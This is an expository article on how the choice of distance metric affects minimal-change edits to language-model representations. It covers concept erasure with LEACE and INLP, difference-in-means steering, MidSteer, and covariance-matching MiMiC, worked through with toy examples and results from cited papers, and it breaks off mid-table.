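# The choice of metric in minimal-change edits to model representations

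## Representations, probes and the idea of a smallest edit

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. It represents each word or word fragment (a *token*) in the text as a vector, a long list of numbers, which it recomputes at each layer. This vector is called a *representation*, or hidden state, and is written x. In the open model Llama-3-8B, each representation has 4,096 numbers. Researchers can change representations while a model runs without changing the model's parameters. Some want to remove a concept, for example to stop a classifier from using people's gender. Others want to push the model towards a concept, such as polite language. Many of their methods are presented as making the smallest change that achieves the goal, but which change is smallest depends on how one measures size, and the available measures can give different answers.

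### From vectors to words

At the last layer, the model has a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, the token's *unembedding vector*. It multiplies this vector and the representation number by number and adds up the results. This sum, the dot product of the two vectors, is the token's *logit*. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. If the logit of "she" is 2 higher than that of "he", the model gives "she" about 7.4 times the probability of "he". Raising every logit by the same amount changes no probability. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) start from this setup in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* when they ask what it means for a concept to be a direction among representations. Representations at earlier layers affect the output less directly, because the remaining layers still process them.

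Gender makes a convenient example of a concept. The test sentences in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) include the opening "When Sam was at the park", which calls for "he", and "When Sarah was at the park", which calls for "she". Suppose one collects the representation at the last word of many such openings and sorts them into two classes. Each class has a mean, and the *difference in means*, d, is the feminine mean minus the masculine mean. The vectors also scatter, and the covariance matrix Σ records how. For any direction u of length one, the number u'Σu is the variance of the representations along u. (The prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product comes out as a single number.)

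A *probe* is a vector w whose dot product with a representation x, w·x, scores the concept, for example high for feminine and low for masculine. Researchers usually fit one to labelled examples with logistic regression. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) instead uses the Fisher discriminant, a probe with an explicit formula, which multiplies d by the inverse of the within-class covariance. The formula includes the covariance because a good detector has to cancel noise as well as follow the difference between the classes.

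For example, suppose a representation has only two numbers. The first is a gender signal (−1 for masculine, +1 for feminine) plus the length of the sentence, which is unrelated to gender and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The second is the length alone. Only the first number differs between the classes on average, so d = (2, 0). But the best probe is w = (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first removes the length and leaves the gender signal exactly. The probe gives both numbers weights of the same size, even though the second carries no information about gender on its own.

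### Erasure, steering and too many ways to do them

An *affine edit* replaces x with Px + b, where P is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. If P is the identity matrix, the edit only adds b to x. Other matrices can delete directions. The vectors that P sends to zero form its *kernel*, and the vectors it can produce form its *range*. A *projection* is a matrix that has the same effect whether it is applied once or twice.

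Such edits serve two purposes. *Erasure* makes a concept unreadable from the representation, while *steering* moves the representation towards one value of the concept. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with toxic language. Erasure is a poor tool there, because a model that can no longer tell toxic from non-toxic text might write more toxic text. The developer instead wants to steer toxic representations to where the non-toxic ones lie. For gender bias, erasure may be what the developer needs. Both kinds of edit can have *off-target effects*, which are changes to anything other than the intended concept.

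Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, test for erasure using *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited representations better than a constant guess. They prove that this holds exactly when the edited classes have the same mean. For an affine edit, the edited means are Pμ₀ + b and Pμ₁ + b, where μ₀ and μ₁ are the original means, so they are equal exactly when Pd = 0, whatever the value of b. Nonlinear classifiers may still predict the concept, because distributions with equal means can differ in other ways.

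The condition Pd = 0 allows many different edits. For representations with 4,096 numbers, P has almost 17 million entries, and the condition puts only 4,096 equations on them. Singh and colleagues point out that an edit mapping every representation to zero would satisfy the condition. That edit would also erase every other concept. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for a "small" edit among the edits that satisfy it, to preserve as much useful information as possible. Earlier work on linear erasure had assumed orthogonal projections because an orthogonal projection takes a point to the nearest point in a subspace. That is true for Euclidean distance, so the methods already relied on a choice of distance before anyone had argued for it.

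### Measuring the size of a change

Write v for a change to a representation, so that the edited vector is x + v. A *metric* is a symmetric matrix M that gives v the squared size v'Mv, a number that is never negative. The literature on erasure and steering offers four main candidates:

- The identity matrix gives ordinary Euclidean length: square the numbers in v and add them up.
- The inverse covariance of the representations gives Mahalanobis distance, under which moves are cheap along directions where the data already vary a lot.
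- The covariance of the unembedding vectors, the basis of the causal inner product, gives the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with every token counting equally.
- The Fisher metric gives the same variance with each token weighted by its current probability, and so differs from one representation to the next.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that steering vectors of equal Euclidean length can change token probabilities by very different amounts. In the extreme case, an edit at the last layer that raises every logit equally does not change the predictions, however long the vector is.

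### The nearest edit

Suppose a probe w gives the current representation some score and the aim is to raise that score by c. Many changes v achieve this, namely all those with w·v = c. To find the smallest of them under M, take M to be invertible and minimise v'Mv subject to that condition. The method of Lagrange multipliers says that at the minimum Mv must be a multiple of w. Hence v is a multiple of M⁻¹w, and the condition w·v = c fixes which multiple:

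v = c M⁻¹w / (w'M⁻¹w)

No change smaller than v satisfies the condition. Any change that satisfies it has the form v + u with w·u = 0, and its squared size is v'Mv + 2u'Mv + u'Mu. The middle term is zero because Mv is a multiple of w, and the last term is positive unless u is zero.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, prove a version of the formula that also covers matrices without an inverse. Under such a metric, movement in some directions has zero length. If movement in one of these directions changes the probe's score, the smallest edit has size zero and the formula fails. *FishBack* avoids this by adding a small multiple of the identity to M, which gives the metric a small Euclidean term.

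In the toy case, turning a masculine representation into a feminine one means raising the probe's score by 2. With M equal to the identity, the formula gives v = (1, −1), which moves the gender signal only halfway and gets the rest of the increase by falsifying the recorded sentence length. With the inverse covariance as M, it gives v = (2, 0), which moves the gender signal all the way and leaves the length alone. Both edits raise the score by 2, and each is the smallest under its own measure. The squared Euclidean size is 2 for the first edit and 4 for the second, while the squared Mahalanobis sizes are 5 and 4. The toy case favors the inverse covariance because sentence length is independent of gender by construction.

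### A probe measures and an edit moves

A common way to steer a model is to fit a probe and add some multiple of the probe vector w to the representation. This is the nearest edit under Euclidean distance, where M is the identity and M⁻¹w equals w, but generally not under other metrics. Calling such an edit minimal therefore implicitly assumes Euclidean distance.

Probes and changes are both lists of 4,096 numbers, but they respond differently to new units. Suppose someone records the second number of the toy representation in units a tenth as large. The second number of every representation, and of every change, becomes ten times larger, and the probe's second weight has to become ten times smaller to keep its scores the same. In the new units the probe is (1, −0.1), and adding it shifts the sentence length by a hundredth as much as before, for the same shift in the gender signal. Adding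 the probe therefore gives a different edit in different units. The formula gives the same edit in both if M changes along with the units. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove more generally that no rule for turning probes into changes gives consistent results under every change of coordinates unless one supplies an inner product, which is what a metric is. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call the addition of a probe to a representation a "type mismatch".

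Park and colleagues (2023) show that the training objective does not single out the model's own coordinates at the last layer. If all unembedding vectors are multiplied by any invertible matrix and a compensating change is made to the representations, every predicted probability stays the same. Since the objective depends only on these probabilities, it gives no reason to prefer the Euclidean inner product in one version of the coordinates over another.

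In real models too, a probe's weights can point in a different direction from the difference between class means. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes to detect which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning lead it to the right answer. To build directions for changing the model, they used the class means instead of the probe weights. They explain that a classifier's weights also cancel noise and in general do not point along the difference between the classes, and they found this in their own probes. Sadeghi and Becker show that, for the Fisher discriminant, multiplying the probe by the covariance of the data, as the formula does when M is the inverse covariance, gives the difference in means up to a scale factor. The smallest edit for that probe under Mahalanobis distance is therefore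 along the difference in means.

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether the distinction affects behaviour. In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, they built a series of directions running from a covariance-adjusted probe to the difference in means, and compared them at steering strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probes ranked a random example with the concept above one without it 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the difference in means. Directions closer to the difference in means generally steered better. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and directions in between did better by 27–56%. That gain shrank or vanished when the probing and steering texts matched. So a good probe can be a poor steering direction, but how poor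 depends on the concept, and the study covers few concepts.

### Three questions inside "minimal"

Which edit is smallest depends on the metric, the representations over which one averages the change, and the condition the edit must meet. Published methods differ on all three.

| Method | Size of the change | Representations | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues, erasure | Euclidean, among others | both classes | equal class means |
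| Singh and colleagues, mean matching | Euclidean | the class to be moved | equal class means |
| Singh and colleagues, mean and covariance matching | Euclidean | the class to be moved | equal means and equal covariances |
| Park and colleagues (2026) | change in predicted probabilities | a single one | a chosen probe score |
| Wang and colleagues | Fisher metric, carried back to an earlier layer | a single one | a chosen change in probe score |

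The three Euclidean rows give three different edits, although all use the same measure of size and each is optimal under its own constraints. Belrose and colleagues' eraser changes both classes and deletes a direction. When Singh and colleagues allow only one class to move and require equal means, the best edit just adds the difference in means. When they also require equal covariances, the edit has to reshape that class's scatter too.

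The choice of data matters most when the metric varies. The Fisher metric depends on the text so far, so Entesari and colleagues average it over texts that the unsteered model generates and use that one matrix for the whole procedure. They also prove bounds on the error, which grows with the size of the steering, partly because a steered model generates different texts from those in the average.

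The condition can fail in a less visible way. Fixing a probe score at c makes sense if every representation with that score expresses the concept to the same degree. Park and colleagues (2026) need this assumption for their optimality proof and call it "a stringent requirement". People fit probes on limited data, and a score may not mean the same thing after an edit moves the representation away from that data. The smallest edit that reaches the target score can therefore fail to change the concept as intended.

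## Edits that are the same under every fixed metric

An affine edit Px + b erases a two-class concept only if Pd = 0, and many matrices P satisfy this condition. Choosing the smallest edit among them requires a metric, but in *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues proved that the same edit is smallest under Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance and every other metric whose matrix M is fixed. The most common form of steering, which adds the difference in means, has the same property.

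### The LEACE formula

LEACE is short for least-squares concept erasure. It minimises the average squared size of the change, E[(PX + b − X)'M(PX + b − X)], where X is a representation drawn at random from the data and E stands for the average. The condition is that no entry of the edited representation has any covariance with the label Z. This label is a list with one entry per class, equal to 1 for the example's own class and 0 for the others. The matrix Σ_XZ holds the covariance of each entry of X with each entry of Z. Editing multiplies this matrix by P, and adding b has no effect on it, so the condition is

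PΣ_XZ = 0

With two classes, every column of Σ_XZ is a multiple of d, and the condition is Pd = 0 again. With k classes, the columns span at most k − 1 dimensions, and P has to send all of them to zero. The solution is

P* = I − W⁺ P_(WΣ_XZ) W, with b* = μ − P*μ

Here W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the data covariance Σ. Representations multiplied by W have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which works like an ordinary inverse but ignores directions in which the data do not vary. P_(WΣ_XZ) is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ, the directions that separate the class means after whitening. The formula whitens the representation, projects it onto those directions, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from the original. The bias b* keeps the overall mean μ unchanged. Any other bias would add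 a constant shift and make the change larger.

For two classes, the formula becomes much simpler. If the data have mean zero and Σ has an inverse, it reduces to

P*x = x − d (w·x) / (w·d), where w = Σ⁻¹d

The vector w is the Fisher discriminant up to scale, so LEACE uses the best probe to determine how much to remove and then removes it along the difference in means. A least-squares regression of entry i of the representation on the probe score w·x has slope dᵢ/(w·d). LEACE subtracts this multiple of the score from the entry, leaving the part that the score cannot linearly predict.

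Implementers should copy the formula from the original paper, because Singh and colleagues' restatement mistakenly has the square root of Σ instead of the inverse square root. The misprinted version still erases the concept, but its edit is no longer the smallest.

### Orthogonal and oblique projections

Two earlier methods also satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0. *Mean projection*, by Haghighatkhah and colleagues (2022), removes a representation's component along d, giving x − d (d·x)/(d·d). *Spectral attribute removal*, by Shao and colleagues (2023), finds the main directions in the columns of Σ_XZ and projects them out. It satisfies the condition if it removes all of them, and for two classes it is then identical to mean projection. Belrose and colleagues proved that both methods achieve linear guardedness.

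For two classes, mean projection and LEACE have the same kernel, the line along d, but their ranges can differ. The outputs of mean projection are perpendicular to d, so it is an *orthogonal* projection. The outputs of LEACE are perpendicular to w. When w and d point in different directions, LEACE is an *oblique* projection, meaning its range is not perpendicular to its kernel.

The nearest-point argument for orthogonal projections applies only after the subspace has been chosen. The condition Pd = 0 specifies what the edit deletes but not the range of P.

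Belrose and colleagues give an example with four data points. It is the toy case of gender and sentence length with the two numbers in the opposite order and the length restricted to −1 and 1. The first number, X₁, is the length, and the second is X₁ + Z, where Z is the class, here coded as 1 or −1. The difference in means is d = (0, 2), so an orthogonal projection has to set the second number to zero. LEACE instead replaces the second number with a copy of the first, because the first still predicts part of the second.

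| Class | Original | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

After either edit, the two classes are indistinguishable. Mean projection moves two of the points by a distance of 2 and leaves the others alone, so the average squared distance is 2. LEACE moves all four points by 1, for an average of 1. (The misprinted formula gives 3.25, which is worse than the orthogonal projection.)

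Both edits change only the second number, so using another metric M multiplies the squared size of each change by the weight M gives that number. If the weight is 100, the average squared sizes are 200 and 100. Their ratio is 2 for any nonzero weight, and if the weight is zero, both edits have size zero.

In any two-class problem, mean projection and LEACE both move representations only along d, the difference between the class means, so the ratio of their mean squared edit sizes is the same under every fixed metric M. The mean projection edit size divided by the LEACE edit size is (d'Σd)(d'Σ⁻¹d)/(d'd)², where Σ is the covariance of the data. This ratio is 1 when d lies along a principal axis of the data and larger otherwise.

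A drawback of oblique projections is that they can make individual vectors longer. In the table, LEACE turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model in turn, the representations at certain layers of some models grew until the computation overflowed. SAL never caused this. Their remedy was to mix the LEACE and SAL matrices just enough to stop the total variance from rising. The mixture is still a valid edit because any weighted average of two matrices that satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0 also satisfies it. In theory, LEACE cannot raise the total variance of the data it was fitted on, because the residuals of a regression never vary more than the original data. The growth probably came from rounding errors or from representations unlike those in the fitting data.

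### Why the metric drops out

The proof is short. Suppose the data have mean zero, so that b plays no role. Let P be any matrix with PΣ_XZ = 0, and write D for the difference P − P*. Both matrices satisfy the condition, so DΣ_XZ = 0 as well. The change that P makes is

PX − X = (P*X − X) + DX

We can handle all metrics at once with the matrix S(P) = E[(PX − X)(PX − X)'], which contains the average products of the entries of this change. The average squared size of the change under M is the trace of M·S(P), the sum of its diagonal entries. Multiplying out S(P) gives S(P*) + DΣD' + DΣ(P* − I)' + (P* − I)ΣD', where the last two terms are transposes of each other.

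With two classes, P* − I equals −dw'/(w·d), so the cross term is −(DΣw)d'/(w·d). Since w = Σ⁻¹d, the product Σw is just d, and Dd = 0. The cross term vanishes. The same cancellation works for more classes, with the columns of Σ_XZ in place of d. This leaves

S(P) = S(P*) + DΣD'

Under any metric M, the average squared change made by any other edit therefore equals that of P* plus the average of (DX)'M(DX), which is never negative. If M gives some direction zero weight, or the data do not vary along it, other edits may make an equally small change, but none can make a smaller one.

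Belrose and colleagues reach the same result by a different argument, which shows more clearly why M does not matter. They choose axes along which M is diagonal, so the cost is a weighted sum with one term per coordinate. Row i of P determines only coordinate i of the output, and the condition PΣ_XZ = 0 applies to each row separately. The problem therefore splits into one independent problem per coordinate, 4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B. The weight M gives a coordinate multiplies the cost of every candidate row by the same factor, so it does not change which row is best.

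The nearest edit to a single representation, v = cM⁻¹w/(w'M⁻¹w), depends on M. The edit only has to satisfy one equation, w·v = c, so a larger change in one coordinate can make up for a smaller change in another, and M determines which combination of changes is smallest. Erasure doesn't allow this tradeoff, because each coordinate has to lose its own covariance with the label. Otherwise a classifier could use that coordinate alone to beat a constant guess.

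For each coordinate, the task is to find the combination of the original entries that has no covariance with the label and is closest, in mean square, to the original coordinate. How close two such combinations are on average depends on how the entries vary together, which is why the covariance matrix Σ appears in P*. Σ would appear there even if size were measured by Euclidean distance, so its presence doesn't mean that Mahalanobis distance was chosen as the metric. A different collection of texts has a different Σ and may well give a different edit, so users of LEACE still have to choose the data even though they don't have to choose a metric.

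### Changing the coordinates

Changing the coordinates of the representations has much the same effect as changing the metric. If we replace every representation x with Ax, for some invertible matrix A, Euclidean distance in the new coordinates corresponds to the metric A'A in the old ones. LEACE is best under both the Euclidean metric and A'A, so fitting it in the new coordinates and converting the result back gives the original edit.

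Other erasure methods lack this property. *Iterative null-space projection* (INLP), an earlier method, fits a linear classifier, removes the direction of its weights with an orthogonal projection, and repeats on what is left until the classifier fails. Some researchers have used the number of rounds to measure how many dimensions a concept occupies. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that this number depends on the coordinates. They take two independent random numbers, S and N, let the sign of S be the class, and set the representation to (S + aN, N). Changing a expresses the same information in different coordinates, but the method needs one round when a = 0 and two for any other value. In 20 simulated runs with large samples, it always stopped after one round when a = 0 and always ran at least two when a was between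 0.5 and 2.

In the toy case, where a = 1, the representation is (gender + length, length) and the best probe is (1, −1). Deleting the probe's direction leaves half the gender signal in each number, because the probe does not point along the difference in means. Jin and colleagues prove that the count does not depend on the coordinates if the metric used for the projections changes with them. The covariance matrix changes this way, and any other metric also works if it is converted properly.

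INLP's choice of direction also makes it remove more dimensions than necessary. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information, with 18 categories, from the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a classifier able to do better than always guessing the most common category.

### Steering with the difference in means

If an edit can change only the masculine representations and must make their mean equal the feminine mean, the smallest affine edit adds d, the feminine mean minus the masculine mean, to each of them. Singh and colleagues prove this for Euclidean distance in their Proposition 4.1, using Lagrange multipliers.

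A different argument covers every fixed metric M. The condition forces the average change to be d, so any permitted change is d plus a deviation that averages to zero. Its average squared size under M is d'Md plus the average squared size of the deviation. The first term is the same for all permitted edits, and the second is zero when the edit only adds d. No permitted edit is therefore smaller on average than adding d, and this includes nonlinear edits because the argument does not assume that the edit is affine. The argument does not apply when Singh and colleagues also require equal covariances, because a constant shift no longer meets the condition.

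In the proposition, the goal is to match the means. In a blog post about additive edits, EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, gives another reason to use the same direction, based on the possibility that the labels don't capture the concept the model uses. Human labels for truth, for example, may contain common misconceptions, or the model may use a concept that merely correlates with truth. Suppose the model's concept is a linear score β·x + α, with β unknown, and assume only that the score can predict the labels better than a constant guess. EleutherAI proves that β·d must then be positive. Conversely, if β·d > 0, the score predicts the labels better than a constant after suitable rescaling and shifting.

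Adding d to a representation therefore raises every score that meets this assumption. For a vector u in any other direction, there is some β with β·d > 0 and β·u < 0, so adding u could move the model's concept the wrong way. In the toy case, one such score is β = (1, 3). Adding the difference in means, (2, 0), raises it by 2, but adding the best probe, (1, −1), lowers it by 2.

EleutherAI's proof compares vectors of Euclidean length one, but the choice of length doesn't affect the direction. The guarantee is fairly weak because it covers only the sign of the effect, and a score that barely tracks the labels may barely move.

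### When the label is available

LEACE estimates the concept from the representation because it gets no labels at run time. Researchers who study a model on labelled texts have the labels and can make a smaller edit. EleutherAI's post on *oracle LEACE* derives this edit by predicting each entry from the label, rather than from a probe score, and keeping the remainder. For two classes of equal size, this subtracts d/2 from every feminine representation and adds d/2 to every masculine one, which moves both means to their midpoint. The problem again splits into a separate problem for each coordinate, and the edit is smallest under every fixed metric.

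Ordinary LEACE makes larger edits on average than the oracle because it doesn't know the label. For two classes of equal size, the oracle edit has an average squared size of d'Md/4. For LEACE, the average is d'Md(1/4 + 1/q), where q is the squared number of standard deviations between the two class means along the best probe. The LEACE average is twice the oracle's if the means are two standard deviations apart, and 4% larger if they are ten standard deviations apart. Neither ratio depends on the metric.

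A serious side effect of the oracle edit is that it can make the concept easier to detect with nonlinear methods. For example, if one entry of the representation takes only whole numbers and its mean is 0.2 higher in the feminine class, the oracle edit subtracts 0.1 from that entry for feminine texts and adds 0.1 for masculine ones. The means are now equal, but the digit after the decimal point identifies the class. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on such edited data were often better at extracting the concept than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the label, because it computes its output from the representation alone. EleutherAI suspects that the oracle version is most useful with a frozen model, which cannot adapt to these traces.

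### Replacing one concept with another

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, extend LEACE from deleting concepts to exchanging them. Let Z₁ mark the texts about a source concept, such as horses, and Z₂ those about a target, such as motorcycles. Their condition is that the edited representations have the same covariance with Z₁ as the original ones had with Z₂:

Cov(PX + b, Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂)

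For one pair of concepts, whose source and target markers have covariances s₁ and s₂ with X, the best edit adds (s₂ − s₁)(s₁'Σ⁻¹x)/(s₁'Σ⁻¹s₁) to each centred representation x. The edit scores the source concept with a probe and moves the representation from source towards target in proportion to the score. If s₂ is zero, the edit is LEACE. If there are only two classes and s₂ = −s₁, the edit makes twice the LEACE change, which swaps the class means. The paper calls this variant LEACE-Switch.

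MidSteer is the smallest edit of its kind under any fixed M, though Gaintseva and colleagues state and prove this only for the Euclidean norm. The condition again gives each row of P its own equations, so the proof above carries over with P* replaced by the new solution.

They also show that the standard steering recipes, which remove or flip the component of a representation along the difference in means, are optimal if the data have mean zero and are already whitened. In general, these recipes are orthogonal projections or reflections, which can change the representations more than necessary, as described above.

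The experiments compare LEACE-Switch and MidSteer with a standard recipe. In the image generator SDXL, all three turned horses into motorcycles about equally well, judged by a score for how well an image matches a word. But the standard recipe and LEACE-Switch, which are symmetric, also turned motorcycles into horses. For prompts that asked for a motorcycle, the motorcycle score fell from 70.7 to 52.9 with the standard recipe and to 53.3 with LEACE-Switch, while MidSteer left it at 70.7. LEACE-Switch and MidSteer differ because they satisfy different conditions, not because of the choice of metric, since each is optimal under every metric.

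Comparing the standard recipe with LEACE-Switch shows the effect of the oblique projection more directly, because both aim at the same reversal. By a common measure of the distance between two sets of images, the standard recipe altered images of cows, pigs and dogs more than LEACE-Switch did (42.7 against 25.2 for cows), but it altered images of legislators slightly less (24.6 against 28.2). An edit that is smallest on average may not be smallest for every kind of input.

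The edits to the language model Llama-2-7B-chat were meant to turn toxicity into helpfulness. MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, and LEACE-Switch lowered it to 0.346. The standard recipe left it at 0.380 and cut the score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11. All three methods were run at strength 5, which is five times the prescribed change for MidSteer and two and a half times the prescribed reversal for the other two.

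### What the result assumes

The invariance rests on four premises, and each of them can fail in practice.

- The matrix M is the same for every representation. Belrose and colleagues remark that M can stand for a local approximation to a divergence such as KL divergence. That approximation has a different matrix at each representation, however, and the theorem covers only a single matrix for all of them.
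- Every affine map is allowed. Suppose a developer insists on a symmetric matrix P in the four-point example. The best choice under Euclidean distance keeps the first number as it is, but under Mahalanobis distance the best choice halves it. Symmetry links the rows of P, so the problem no longer splits up.
- The cost is the average of squared sizes, which add up coordinate by coordinate. Plain distances do not. In the four-point example, mean projection and LEACE tie at an average distance of 1.
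- The condition has the form PA = B, with fixed matrices A and B, so that it binds each row separately. Being linear in P is not enough. The requirement that one particular probe w stop separating the class means, w'Pd = 0, is linear, but it links the rows, and the best edit then moves representations along M⁻¹w. Equal covariances are a quadratic condition and fall outside the result altogether.

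When all four conditions hold, changing M cannot make the edit preserve a chosen feature any better. Suppose a developer wants to erase gender but keep a probe u that scores a person's height. LEACE already changes the height score as little as any affine eraser can, in mean square, because the proof also applies to the metric that counts only changes in u·x. Choosing a metric that weights changes in the height score more heavily therefore increases the measured size of the edit but doesn't change the edit.

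The average squared change in the height score is (u·d)²/(d'Σ⁻¹d). If the two classes have the same average height score, u·d is zero and LEACE preserves the score exactly. If the averages differ, someone could use the height score alone to guess gender better than chance, so every eraser has to change it. A developer who wants to protect other information has to change the condition that the edit must satisfy. For example, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) require the eraser to preserve the subspaces that matter for a chosen task.

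## Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance: when the choice changes the edit

The smallest erasing edit is the same under every fixed metric, but the choice of metric changes the smallest edit for other goals, such as setting a probe's score to a given value or giving one class the covariance of another.

### Moving one representation to a probe threshold

The smallest change that raises a linear probe's score by c is cM⁻¹w/(w'M⁻¹w), where w is the probe's weight vector and M is the matrix that defines the metric. This change points along w under Euclidean distance (M = I) and along Σw under Mahalanobis distance (M = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is a covariance matrix of the representations). For the Fisher discriminant, Σw points along the difference in class means d, whether Σ is the covariance of all the data or the covariance within classes. For most other probes, these two choices of Σ give different edits.

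For example, suppose the probe reads only the first of two numbers, so w = (1, 0), and the covariance matrix is Σ = [[4, 2], [2, 2]]. To raise the score by 1, the Euclidean edit adds 1 to the first number only. The Mahalanobis edit is (4, 2)/4 = (1, 0.5), so it also adds 0.5 to the second number.

| Edit | Change | Squared Euclidean size | Squared Mahalanobis size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
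| Mahalanobis | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The 0.5 is a regression slope. In these data, representations whose first number is 1 higher have a second number 0.5 higher on average. In general, the Mahalanobis edit moves each entry by the amount a regression on the probe score would predict.

The sizes in the last column follow from this. The first number has a standard deviation of 2, so raising it by 1 moves it half a standard deviation and adds 0.25 to the size of both edits. The part of the second number that the first can't predict has a standard deviation of 1. The Euclidean edit keeps the second number fixed while its predicted value rises by 0.5, which leaves it half a standard deviation below the prediction and adds another 0.25.

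Whether the shift in the second number is harmful depends on what that number represents. Suppose the first number tracks how formal a text is and the second tracks its average word length. Formal writing tends to use longer words, so someone who wants formal text probably wants the longer words too. The Euclidean edit would push the model towards formal text with oddly short words. Now suppose the second number tracks whether the text is about law, and the two numbers are correlated only because the formal texts in the dataset were contracts. Then the Mahalanobis edit pushes the model towards legal topics for no good reason. The covariance matrix is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. With new data in which formality and legal topics were uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis edit would be (1, 0), the same as the Euclidean one.

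Accidents of this kind can make steering worse. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) created one deliberately in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, sorted the instructions into five topics, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. Their baseline steering vector was the mean for the target concept minus the average of all the class means. On the lopsided data, this vector pointed mostly along the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.849. The steering score, which combines the strength of the concept with fluency and instruction-following, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583.

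The paper's own method doesn't need topic labels. It measures how widely each concept's representations scatter around a common center and keeps the directions along which the target concept scatters more than the others. It then projects the steering vector onto these directions. On the unbalanced data it scored 0.543, only 12% below its score on the balanced data.

The method treats variance in nearly the opposite way to Mahalanobis distance. If the covariance includes the other classes, wide scatter in those classes along a direction makes the same movement along it count as a shorter Mahalanobis distance. Here, that scatter is a reason to avoid the direction. The probe Σ⁻¹d also shrinks the high-variance parts of d. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that directions partway between the probe and the difference in means sometimes steer best.

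### LEACE as a Mahalanobis projection

For two classes, LEACE moves every representation to the Mahalanobis-nearest point on the discriminant's hyperplane. Suppose the data has mean zero, and let w = Σ⁻¹d. The hyperplane is the set of points with w·x = 0, where the probe gives every representation the same score. Moving x there requires a score change of −w·x, and the formula with M = Σ⁻¹ gives the edit −d(w·x)/(w·d), which is exactly the LEACE edit. Whitening has the same effect in LEACE's general formula, because Euclidean distance between whitened vectors equals Mahalanobis distance between the original ones.

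This may seem to contradict the invariance result. The Euclidean projection onto the same hyperplane is, by definition, a smaller Euclidean change for every single representation. But the Euclidean projection doesn't erase the concept. It replaces x with x − w(w·x)/(w·w), which turns the difference in means into

d − w(w·d)/(w·w)

The remaining difference between the class means is zero only if d lies along w. Otherwise the two classes have the same average score on the old probe, but their means still differ in other directions, where a new classifier can detect the concept. The invariance result compares only edits that make the class means equal, which excludes this smaller edit.

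Iterative null-space projection (INLP) uses the Euclidean projection, which is why it needs several rounds. In the toy case of gender and sentence length, the first round leaves both numbers equal to the length plus half the gender signal. The next classifier weights the two numbers equally, and deleting its direction leaves (0, 0) for every text, so INLP removes the sentence length along with the gender signal. LEACE gives (length, length) in one step, which removes the gender signal and keeps the length.

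In the BERT test from *LEACE*, INLP removed 360 of the model's 768 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. After a deletion as large as INLP's, it is hard to tell whether any change in the model's output comes from losing the concept or from losing other information removed with it.

### Matching covariances as well as means

To make the classes harder for nonlinear classifiers to tell apart, Singh and colleagues derived a second steering edit, called MiMiC (Minimally Modified Counterfactuals), that gives the source class both the mean and the covariance of the target class. Write μ₀ and Σ₀ for the mean and covariance of the source class, and μ₁ and Σ₁ for those of the target. The edit is Px + b with

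P = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2), b = μ₁ − Pμ₀

The new covariance is PΣ₀P', and multiplying this out gives Σ₁, as required.

Many other matrices would also do. One can whiten the source data, rotate them by any angle, and then stretch them to the covariance of the target. Whitened data have the same variance in every direction, so the rotation doesn't affect the final covariance. It does affect where each individual representation ends up, and this is how the metric comes in. Under a metric M, the average squared size of any permitted edit is

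d'Md + tr(MΣ₀) + tr(MΣ₁) − 2 tr(MPΣ₀)

where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on the rotation. It measures how strongly the new value of each coordinate covaries with the old one, weighted by M. The smallest edit keeps the coordinates with the most weight closest to their old values.

MiMiC is the solution for Euclidean distance. For any other invertible M, one can multiply all representations by M^(1/2), apply the same formula to the new covariances, and convert the resulting matrix back. For example, suppose the class means are equal, the source covariance is the identity, and the target covariance is [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The table compares the Euclidean solution with the solution for a metric that gives the first coordinate four times the weight of the second.

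| Metric M | Best matrix P | Squared size under the identity | Squared size under diag(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| identity | [[1.366, 0.366], [0.366, 1.366]] | 0.536 | 1.340 |
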